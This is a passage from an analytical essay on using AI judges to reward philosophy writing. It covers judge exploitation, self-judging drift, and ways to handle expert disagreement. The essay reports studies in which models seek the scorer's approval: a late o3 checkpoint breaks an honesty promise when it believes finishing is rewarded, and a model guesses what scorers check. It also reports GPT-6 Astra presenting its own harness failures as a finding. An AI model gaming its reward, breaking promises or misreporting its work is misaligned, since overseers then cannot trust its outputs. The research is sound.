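The rule that a positive J leads to learning assumes that the judge passes every kind of bad essay equally often. Suppose instead that a model writes sound essays, plainly weak essays, and weak essays that sound authoritative:

| Kind of essay | Share at the start | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40% | 70% |
| Plainly weak | 50% | 10% |
| Weak but authoritative | 10% | 90% |

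At the start, the judge passes only 23% of the weak essays, so J is a healthy 0.47. In the simplest version of the dynamics that Rad and colleagues describe, each kind of essay becomes more or less common according to how its pass rate compares with the average. The share of sound essays first rises to about 60%, then falls towards zero because the weak essays that sound authoritative pass even more often. By the end J is −0.2, even though the judge hasn't changed, because nearly all the weak essays it grades are now authoritative ones.

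A developer who stopped training halfway would conclude that the reward worked. The pass rate rises throughout training, so noticing that the essays have started to get worse requires showing later ones to graders who had no part in training the judge.

A model can earn especially high reward when the reward favours mistakes it already makes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared training on correct answers with training on wrong answers that a model had generated. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers because it already tended to give them. Its answers also became less varied, which left it fewer chances to come across a correct one. Random wrong answers would have been harder for the model to match.

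Something similar happens when a model's own majority vote decides the reward. If the most common answer is wrong, the answers that share the mistake are rewarded and the correct ones are not. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) therefore adds the shares of these two groups to get the share of wrong rewards. If six of ten answers make the same mistake, three are right and one is wrong in some other way, nine of the ten rewards are wrong. If only four make the same mistake, three are right and three are wrong in different ways, seven rewards are wrong. The paper finds that rewarding each answer in proportion to how common it is can reduce the error. But the common mistake still gets a higher reward than the correct answer, so training continues to favour it.

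These experiments used code, arithmetic and other tasks with checkable answers, so researchers could count the errors. In philosophy, a mistake shared by writer and judge is harder to notice, and a model that judged its own essays could keep approving the same mistakes for a long time.

### A model trained on its own moral arguments

The moral-argument study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, described earlier as finding that steadier verdicts weren't better, used a model in this way. They extracted 185 candidate dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. To rule out easy compromises, they used a logic program to keep only the 156 in which a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical theories, including Kant's and utilitarianism.

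For each dilemma and theory, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments. The same model then compared every pair twice, once in each order, making 56 judgements. If reversing the order changed its preference, the pair counted as a tie. Each argument's reward combined its record in these comparisons with a penalty for being longer than the other seven. Because the same model wrote and judged the arguments, training changed the judge as well as the writer.

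Before training, the judge looked reasonable. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it reached a stable preference in about two thirds of cases, and 78.5% of those preferences matched the ratings of crowd workers. Agreement ranged from little better than chance when the crowd had only a slight preference to 93.3% when the crowd's preference was strongest.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also compared a larger Gemma 4 model with three experts on argument quality. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two graders rank the same items, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The model scored 0.47, 0.45 and 0.45 with the three experts, whose scores with each other ranged from 0.428 to 0.545. By the usual standard, it judged arguments about as well as an expert. However, the reward came only from the smaller model, which had been checked against crowd ratings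 but no other human judgements.

During training, the arguments became more prescriptive. Sentences got shorter, "because" and "even if" became rarer, and "must" and "should" became much more common. Of the 101 style and layout features the study tracked, the reward most strongly favoured words like "must" and "should". Features that the reward favoured more also tended to spread more, with a correlation of 0.61. The model had learned a way of talking rather than a moral doctrine, since the change was similar for nearly all of the ethical theories.

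The model carried this manner into new tasks. When people asked for advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But the model sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%), and it accepted a slanted description of the situation more often (in 7.5% of replies, up from 5.2%). The last two figures are the model's own assessments. When the larger Gemma model scored the same replies, the rise was 4.3 percentage points, from a much higher starting rate.

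De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the most readily available premise, which is the one in the question. A user who writes "my selfish sister won't lend me money" has already supplied part of a verdict by calling her selfish. The reward didn't penalise the model for starting from a false premise. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested whether decisiveness and acceptance of the user's framing rise together during training.

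After training, the model was steadier elsewhere but less consistent as a judge. Reversing the order of two human-written arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. When its preference stayed the same in both orders, it matched the crowd's as often as before, so checking only the accuracy of those preferences would not have revealed the change.

The length penalty had a similar gap. Without it, the judge favoured longer arguments, and the penalty removed that preference within each group of eight. But the average argument grew from 780 to 1,078 words, because a penalty for being longer than the rest of the group can't stop the whole group from getting longer. A direct word limit would have prevented this, though probably not the growing use of "must".

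It's less clear that the judge's errors caused the poorer moral judgement. The model practised defending an assigned theory, while the fables tested whether it could identify a moral, so some of the three-point drop could come from training on a narrow task. Each version of the training ran only once, and nobody graded the model's arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also didn't train a model against a fixed judge, so the change in style could come from self-judging or from rewarding argument quality in general. Training the same model with the larger judge, and having philosophers grade its arguments before and after, would help separate these explanations.

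### Models that aim at the reward

A model can find the judge's weaknesses by trial and error, but a capable one might also work out what the judge rewards and aim for that directly. This is hard to detect, because a model aiming for good writing and one aiming for a high score behave identically whenever good writing scores highly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a scorer's preferences or users' preferences by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described an automated scorer that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. They call the model reward-seeking if both copies follow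 the scorer. They avoided the simpler method of stating the preferences in a prompt because models sometimes recognise that as a test and choose the answer they expect evaluators to like.

They tested the method on three models deliberately trained to please the scorer, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

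They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the scorer more than earlier ones did. Little changed between versions when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

One test made the model choose between finishing a task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest. In one set of documents, the scorer rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other set reversed this:

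| Version of o3 | Broke promise when scorer rewarded finishing | Broke promise when scorer rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have thought training had made it more trustworthy.

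Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and no one would release a late version of o3 without safety training. But they also point to reasoning about scorers in newer models. Early in its training, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 generated guesses about what a scorer would check and adjusted its answers to match. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression, not based on measurement, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing answers that an AI scorer will rate highly.

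Reward-seeking would make a philosophy judge's repeated errors more harmful, because a model could guess in advance that judges like firm conclusions, without writing thousands of essays to discover it. It can't exploit random errors this way because it can't predict them. Developers could adapt the method to essays by giving two copies of a model different documents. In one copy's documents, the judge would prefer firm conclusions and philosophers would prefer open ones, and in the other's these preferences would be reversed. The difference in how often the two copies reach firm conclusions would show whose preference the model follows.

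### Judges that prefer their own writing

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the content was equally good. The measured bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88%.

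A judge could also overrate work like its own because it would have made the same mistakes. Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that missed the same error would reward the report for its interesting result.

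*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews several possible explanations for a model's preference for its own text. The text may be better, although some bias remains after researchers account for quality. It may be familiar to the model. Or a preference for a certain style may shape both what the model writes and what it rewards, in which case the model favors the style rather than itself.

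The last two explanations have much the same effect on training. If every essay in a batch comes from the judge's own model, a bonus given to all of them cancels out, just as a grader's severity does. But some essays will be more typical of the model than others, and if the judge favours those, an unusual essay has to be better than a typical one to get the same reward. Training then reinforces what is already typical of the model's writing. This is a particular risk in philosophy, where an unfamiliar line of argument may be the best thing about an essay.

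Using another company's model as the judge would remove any preference the judge has for its own text, but not a preference for a style that both models learned from similar data. A more direct test would be to pair human essays with the model's essays, keep the pairs in which philosophers from several traditions clearly prefer the human essay, and count how often the judge picks the model's. Rewriting the human essays in the model's style, without changing their arguments, would then show how much of the judge's preference was due to style.

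## What to reward when experts disagree about the standard

Suppose that half of a large group of philosophers give an essay 40 and the other half give it 70. Each would give it the same mark again next month, and nobody has overlooked anything. They disagree because they want different things from a philosophy essay. Until now, a judge has counted as more reliable than an expert if its scores were closer to the consensus score. This essay's consensus score is 55, which no expert gave, so it isn't obvious that a judge should aim for it.

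A judge trained on these marks will usually aim for it anyway. A common training method minimises the average squared distance between the judge's score, p, and the experts' marks. For this essay, that distance is

½(p − 40)² + ½(p − 70)² = (p − 55)² + 225

which is smallest when p is 55. Now take a competent but dull essay that every expert marks at 55. The judge gives both essays 55, so they earn the same reward, and nothing in the number shows that experts disagree about one of them.

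Recruiting more graders doesn't help. The usual reliability formulas treat the leftover variance of 225 as grader error, which averaging reduces. With 10,000 graders, the average would almost certainly fall within half a point of 55, but no grader would think the essay deserved a 55.

A developer sees only marks in the 40s and 70s and has to find out why they differ. Asking the experts to mark the essay again would expose carelessness. Showing them each other's reasons would expose oversights, as happened with the paraphrased passages in the Descartes essay. If the gap remains after both steps, and a grader's training predicts which mark they give, the experts probably disagree about the standard.

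### Three views of what the marks measure

Perhaps the essay has a true quality, which experts estimate with error. In that case, at least one group is 15 or more points off, and everyone in it makes the same mistake. If each group is equally likely to be right, 55 is a sensible hedge, even though it is wrong if either group is right. A developer who believes in a true quality should therefore try to find out who is mistaken. That can work when a grader has missed an invalid step, but there is no accepted way to do it on a contested question, so developers can't use the true quality to set the reward even if it exists.

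Quality might instead be relative to a school of philosophy. The essay is then a 40 by one standard and a 70 by another, and both consensus scores are correct. Katzav and Vaesen, the critics of partisan editing at *Mind*, come close to this view. Daily Nous reports that they want journals to treat all available and proposed standards as equals. A commenter asked whether this would include a standard that favours papers mentioning the actor John Stamos. Some limit is needed, because otherwise every grader could count as a school of one, whose marks are never mistaken. I think a standard needs, at a minimum, a group of experts who already use it to criticise each other's work and who sometimes admit that they have misapplied it.

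Experts may instead share a standard for only some qualities of an essay, such as validity, accuracy and clarity. Suppose these qualities are worth 40 points, and both groups give the essay 30 of them. The other 60 points are for insight and originality. One group awards 10 of these and the other 40, which produces the totals of 40 and 70. A developer could reward only the qualities with a shared standard, and the essay would get 30 / 40, or 0.75, from both groups.

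Katzav and Vaesen doubt that even these parts are shared. They argue that "clarity" in mainstream journals partly means being easy for other mainstream philosophers to understand and using a limited range of standard forms. The comments on their paper give them some support. One commenter thought that any professional paper should consider obvious objections. Another replied that this was controversial, and that they had tried and failed to introduce such a requirement for their students' senior papers. Bernard Williams, also quoted in the thread, wanted authors to think through most objections and then remove them from the text, like scaffolding from a finished building.

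I think experts still share some parts of the standard, but fewer than it seems. Like referees, philosophers of different schools should mostly agree about misquotations and invalid steps, but they may disagree about whether an essay is clear or should have discussed an objection. An essay that takes small, valid steps to an obvious conclusion could also easily earn a reward based only on the shared parts. So the developer still needs some way to score the rest, and for those parts the view that each school has its own standards seems closest to the truth.

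### How divided philosophers are

*Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith, 2024) cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. About 79% accepted or leaned towards the existence of a world independent of our minds, and 72% accepted or leaned towards the existence of a priori knowledge, which doesn't depend on experience.

Other questions split the same philosophers much more. On free will, 59% were compatibilists, who think we can be free even if prior causes determine what we do. Another 19% thought we have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, and 11% thought we have no free will. Two random respondents would share one of these three views only about 40% of the time. In ethics, 37% chose virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some people choosing more than one.

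The answers also depend heavily on who counts as an expert. Among respondents who chose either theism or atheism, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion chose theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. This may be because believers are more likely to enter the field, or because studying it changes people's minds. If graders' convictions affect their grades, a developer who has specialists mark essays on the existence of God could get a very different consensus score from one who recruits across the profession.

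These divisions don't sort philosophers neatly into a few schools. In a statistical analysis of the answers, the two strongest underlying patterns explained only about 12% and 9% of the variation, so dividing philosophers into two or three camps by opinion would leave most of their differences within the camps. Their standards for essays might be more uniform than their opinions, since about 80% of respondents called themselves analytic philosophers, but the survey didn't cover grading.

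### Whether convictions affect grades

A philosopher can reject free will and still grade essays about it fairly, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether philosophers give higher marks to conclusions they share. The nearest evidence comes from a 1979 experiment that Smith describes, in which people read two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Supporters of the death penalty found the study showing deterrence more convincing, and opponents found the other more convincing.

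Smith also quotes David Chalmers, who says that philosophers sometimes reject a conclusion first and then look for a premise to deny. A grader who does this may sincerely believe that the premise is what's wrong with the essay. The written comment would then look like a criticism of the argument, and neither the developer nor the grader could easily tell that it came from the grader's rejection of the conclusion.

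However, some of Cooper and colleagues' raters agreed about a critique's strength despite holding opposite views of its conclusion. A proper test would record graders' views beforehand, then randomly assign each grader one of two essays that reach opposite conclusions and are matched as closely as possible in quality.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to judge moral dilemmas. In one case, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the boxcar's path. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants who saw the switch case first rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average, while those who had just judged the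 push, or a similar case with a trapdoor, rated it 4.2.

Philosophers were about as easily swayed as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally good or bad when the switch case came first, and 56% when it came second. Wording also affected philosophers' choices between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. When the options were stated as numbers of deaths, 79% took the risk, but only 32% did when the same options were stated as numbers of people saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that familiarity, expertise, a stable prior opinion or instructions to reflect reduced these effects.

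This effect of reading order is evidence of error, because no school of philosophy holds that flipping the switch is worse when you read about it second. It could also produce a 40/70 split between graders who share the same standards, for instance if half of them read a similar essay first. Developers can guard against this by randomising the order of essays and recording it.

It isn't clear how far the result extends beyond such cases. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman failed to replicate their own earlier finding that the order of the cases also changes which moral principles philosophers endorse. The 2020 survey also found an order effect for trolley cases, but hardly any others. It compared answers for 9,900 ordered pairs of questions, and only two differences had a p-value below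 0.0001, when chance alone would produce about one. Grading an essay also takes much longer than the minute or so most participants spent on a dilemma.

Some irrelevant influences last much longer than an order effect. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) tested whether expertise protects philosophers from biases linked to personality, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite it as finding that experts' judgements do differ with personality. Personality would make graders disagree in the same way every time, which could easily look like a disagreement between philosophical schools. A stable split is therefore only weak evidence of two standards worth respecting, so the developer also needs to know what reasons each group gives.

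### Whether agreement is a sign of truth

Smith argues that unanimity among experts is usually no safer to rely on than a split, at least on the big questions. The argument starts from the Condorcet jury theorem. Smith is not very worried about the theorem's independence assumption, since philosophers rarely adopt a view just because a colleague holds it. The problem is the competence assumption, which requires voters to be right more than half the time on average.

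People tend to seek out, produce and favour arguments for what they already believe, so a philosopher's chance of reaching the right answer depends on whether they started with it. Suppose that philosophers who start with the right answer keep it 90% of the time, and those who start with the wrong one switch to the right one 20% of the time. If 60% start out right, their average chance of ending up right is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62, and the majority of a very large panel will almost certainly be right. If only 30% start out right, the average is 0.41, and the majority will almost certainly be wrong. We can't tell which case we are in without already knowing the answer. Smith concludes that agreement among philosophers gives us no reason, not even a weak one, to believe what they agree on.

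Smith considers the objection that philosophers do change their minds, as Frank Jackson did when he gave up his own famous argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. But a bias is only a tendency, so a few such changes don't refute it. Another objection is that scientists are biased too, so the argument would make their agreement worthless. Smith replies that scientists can settle disputes with data more often than philosophers can, and agree more about what counts as evidence.

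I think Smith shows that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but not that it is worthless. Even if we don't know whether a panel's competence is above or below one half, it matters which is more likely. If we think a large panel is above one half on 70% of questions and below it on 30%, we should expect its majority to be right about 70% of the time, so learning its verdict should affect what we believe. Agreement would be worthless only if the two possibilities were about equally likely. Smith's argument doesn't establish that they are, although it makes any particular figure hard to defend, including my 70%.

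Smith's distinction between wide and narrow questions is the more useful part of the paper for developers. The answer to a wide question, such as whether moral facts exist, affects many other answers, and people often have convictions about it before they study philosophy. Fewer people start with convictions about a narrow question, such as whether a particular argument against compatibilism is sound. Agreement on narrow questions may therefore be better evidence, though Smith warns that graders' convictions can still affect how they judge a premise, and that students often pick up strong views from their teachers. The distinction favours labelling single objections over labelling whole essays, and it gives developers a reason not to reward an essay for reaching the majority's conclusion.

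Smith assumes that most philosophical questions have definite answers. If the quality of an essay is instead relative to a school, agreement within the school is evidence of its standard, but not necessarily of any further truth. A judge can learn that standard even if it is a poor one.

### Predicting every grade

A judge can learn more than the average mark by predicting the whole distribution of marks. It gives each possible mark a probability and is trained to put high probability on the marks that experts gave. A good judge would give 40 and 70 a probability of 50% each for the essay that divides experts, and would give 55 a probability of 100% for the dull essay.

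This solves the problem of telling the essays apart, but reinforcement learning normally needs one number. The developer still has to turn the distribution into a reward, and different ways of doing this rank the essays differently:

| Reward | Experts split between 40 and 70 | Every expert gives 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 55 | 55 |
| Lowest mark | 40 | 55 |
| Share of experts giving at least 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
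| Share of experts giving at least 60 | 0.5 | 0 |

Moving the cut-off from 50 to 60 reverses the order of the two essays. With the lower cut-off, the model will learn to write essays that nobody dislikes, and with the higher one, essays that somebody admires. The developer chooses the cut-off, and so decides which kind of essay is rewarded, even though the experts supply the marks.

The prediction also doesn't show why the graders split. A judge could predict the same mix of 40s and 70s for an essay that divides two schools and for one with a fallacy that half of the graders tend to miss. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know who gave each mark.

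### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how each rater would score a new text. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. The system learned from the comments, each rater's past ratings, and facts about the rater such as age and political affiliation. The user specifies what kinds of people should sit on a jury, which typically has 12 seats. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each, and reports the median of those averages.

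When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the system's classifications changed. In predicting individual jurors' judgements on a scale from 0 to 4, the system had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

Suppose a developer builds a jury for philosophy and gives four seats to the school that marks our essay at 40 and eight to the school that marks it at 70. The reward is (4 × 40 + 8 × 70) / 12, or 60. With six seats each, it is 55 again. The developer must still decide how much each school should count, but does so openly, whereas under ordinary averaging the weights depend on which graders happened to be available. The developer can also change the seats later without collecting new labels.

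Training on a jury's average mark can still neglect the minority. If eight of the twelve jurors belong to one school and four to another, a change to the essay that gains three points from each of the eight and loses five from each of the four raises the reward by (8 × 3 − 4 × 5) / 12, or about 0.3. A model that makes many such changes will end up writing for the eight. Rewarding the lower of the two schools' marks would prevent this, but a low mark from either school would then be enough to keep the reward low.

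Philosophy may also have too few labels for this method. Gordon and colleagues had 17,280 raters who had each rated at least 20 comments. A judge trained on Cooper and colleagues' critiques, most of which have only one rating, could reliably predict few graders besides the main one. Gordon and colleagues take the median to limit the effect of a few badly predicted jurors, but they acknowledge that this works less well when errors affect most or all of the jury.

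### When more than one verdict is defensible

Experts may also disagree less than their verdicts suggest. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where a rater has to pick one answer, with response sets, where the rater picks every answer that seems reasonable.

Three essays can each get a pass from half of the experts and a fail from the other half, but for different reasons. On the first, every expert thinks either verdict is defensible and picks one fairly arbitrarily. On the second, half would accept only a pass and half only a fail. The third deserves a pass by everyone's standard, but half of the experts have misread a key step. Forced choice gives the same result for all three. Response sets separate the first essay from the other two, and asking the experts to reread more carefully should reveal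 the third.

This matters when a developer chooses a judge. Suppose experts tend to fail essays when both verdicts seem defensible, while one candidate judge tends to pass them. Under forced-choice labels, each of these passes counts as a mistake, even though every expert would accept it. A worse judge that shares the experts' habit of failing borderline essays could score higher. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the study, reports tests of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The judges selected by standard methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

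The model is still trained on the chosen judge's scores, so better testing doesn't by itself change the reward. But a developer could build a reward from response sets, for example by giving an essay 1 if enough experts consider a pass defensible and 0 otherwise. The essay on which experts hold opposite views would get 1 if the cut-off were half of the experts and 0 if it were 60%. Guerdan and colleagues call the choice of cut-off a policy decision, and I don't see how any amount of data could settle it.

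Response sets also let a grader who is tired or reluctant to criticise call everything defensible. Guerdan and colleagues also assume in their model that all raters make errors at the same rate, which is doubtful for philosophers, given how much even trained essay graders differ in reliability.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge could decline to score an essay when it predicts that experts will disagree about it. The developer can then leave that essay out of the update, but the model could learn to make its weak essays look controversial. Training methods that compare several essays on one question push the model away from those that score below the average. If the average is 55, training would push the model away from an essay that scored 45, but not if the judge had abstained. Counting an abstention as zero would remove this incentive, but would teach the model to avoid anything experts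 might argue about.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) gives some idea of whether language models can predict where experts will disagree. Three people with legal training read 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices and answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy of each, such as whether it follows the text of a law or the purpose behind it. They could choose either side or "hard to say". Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, and a version of kappa for three or more raters was 0.47.

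The models had trouble with many of the same questions that divided the annotators. Annotators agreed least (51%) on whether the law should treat everyone identically or correct for disadvantage, and models agreed with annotators on that question only 48% of the time. Every model also answered "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers.

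Part of this pattern follows from the design. There were only three possible answers, so when all three annotations differ, one must be "hard to say", and a third of the human answers in that group are therefore abstentions. A model that only copied how often annotators abstained would show some of the same trend. The annotators were also describing what an opinion says, which is probably easier to agree on than how good it is.

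Zheng and colleagues kept every annotator's answer and scored the models in several ways. They didn't train anything on these scores, but the scoring rules show what would happen if a developer used them as rewards. Suppose that two annotators choose the text and one chooses the purpose:

| Rule | Model says "text" | Model says "purpose" | Model says "hard to say" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators who agree | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
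| Agreement with the majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with a unanimous answer, or "hard to say" if there is none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model that can tell the annotators are split should still side with the majority under the first two rules, but should abstain under the last. The same annotations can therefore train a cautious model or a decisive one, depending on which rule the developer chooses.

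### Naming the standard in the question

If each school has its own standard, a developer could also name a school in the task. The model would write for that school, and the judge would grade by its standard. The essay that split the experts would get 40 when the task names one school and 70 when it names the other. The user could choose the school, but the developer would still decide which schools to offer and which experts represent them.

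This requires a judge that can apply a standard other than the one it prefers. Another of Zheng and colleagues' tests suggests that this is difficult. They gave models the facts of a case and an anonymous profile of one justice's legal philosophy, and asked how that justice would answer the main legal question. Each case had one majority opinion and one dissent with opposite answers, so a model without a profile would be right exactly half the time. When models had no profile, they gave the majority's answer in 91% of cases, probably because they remembered it. With a profile, they predicted the justice's answer correctly 62% of the time overall, but only 41% of the time for dissenters.

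The profiles helped, since without them the models were right about the dissenters only 9% of the time. No model could be expected to get every case right, because a justice's philosophy doesn't fully determine the decision. But a model that grades philosophy essays and has the same weakness would often apply the dominant standard when the task names a minority one. A developer would need to test it separately on each school's essays, using graders from that school, before trusting the labels on its scores.
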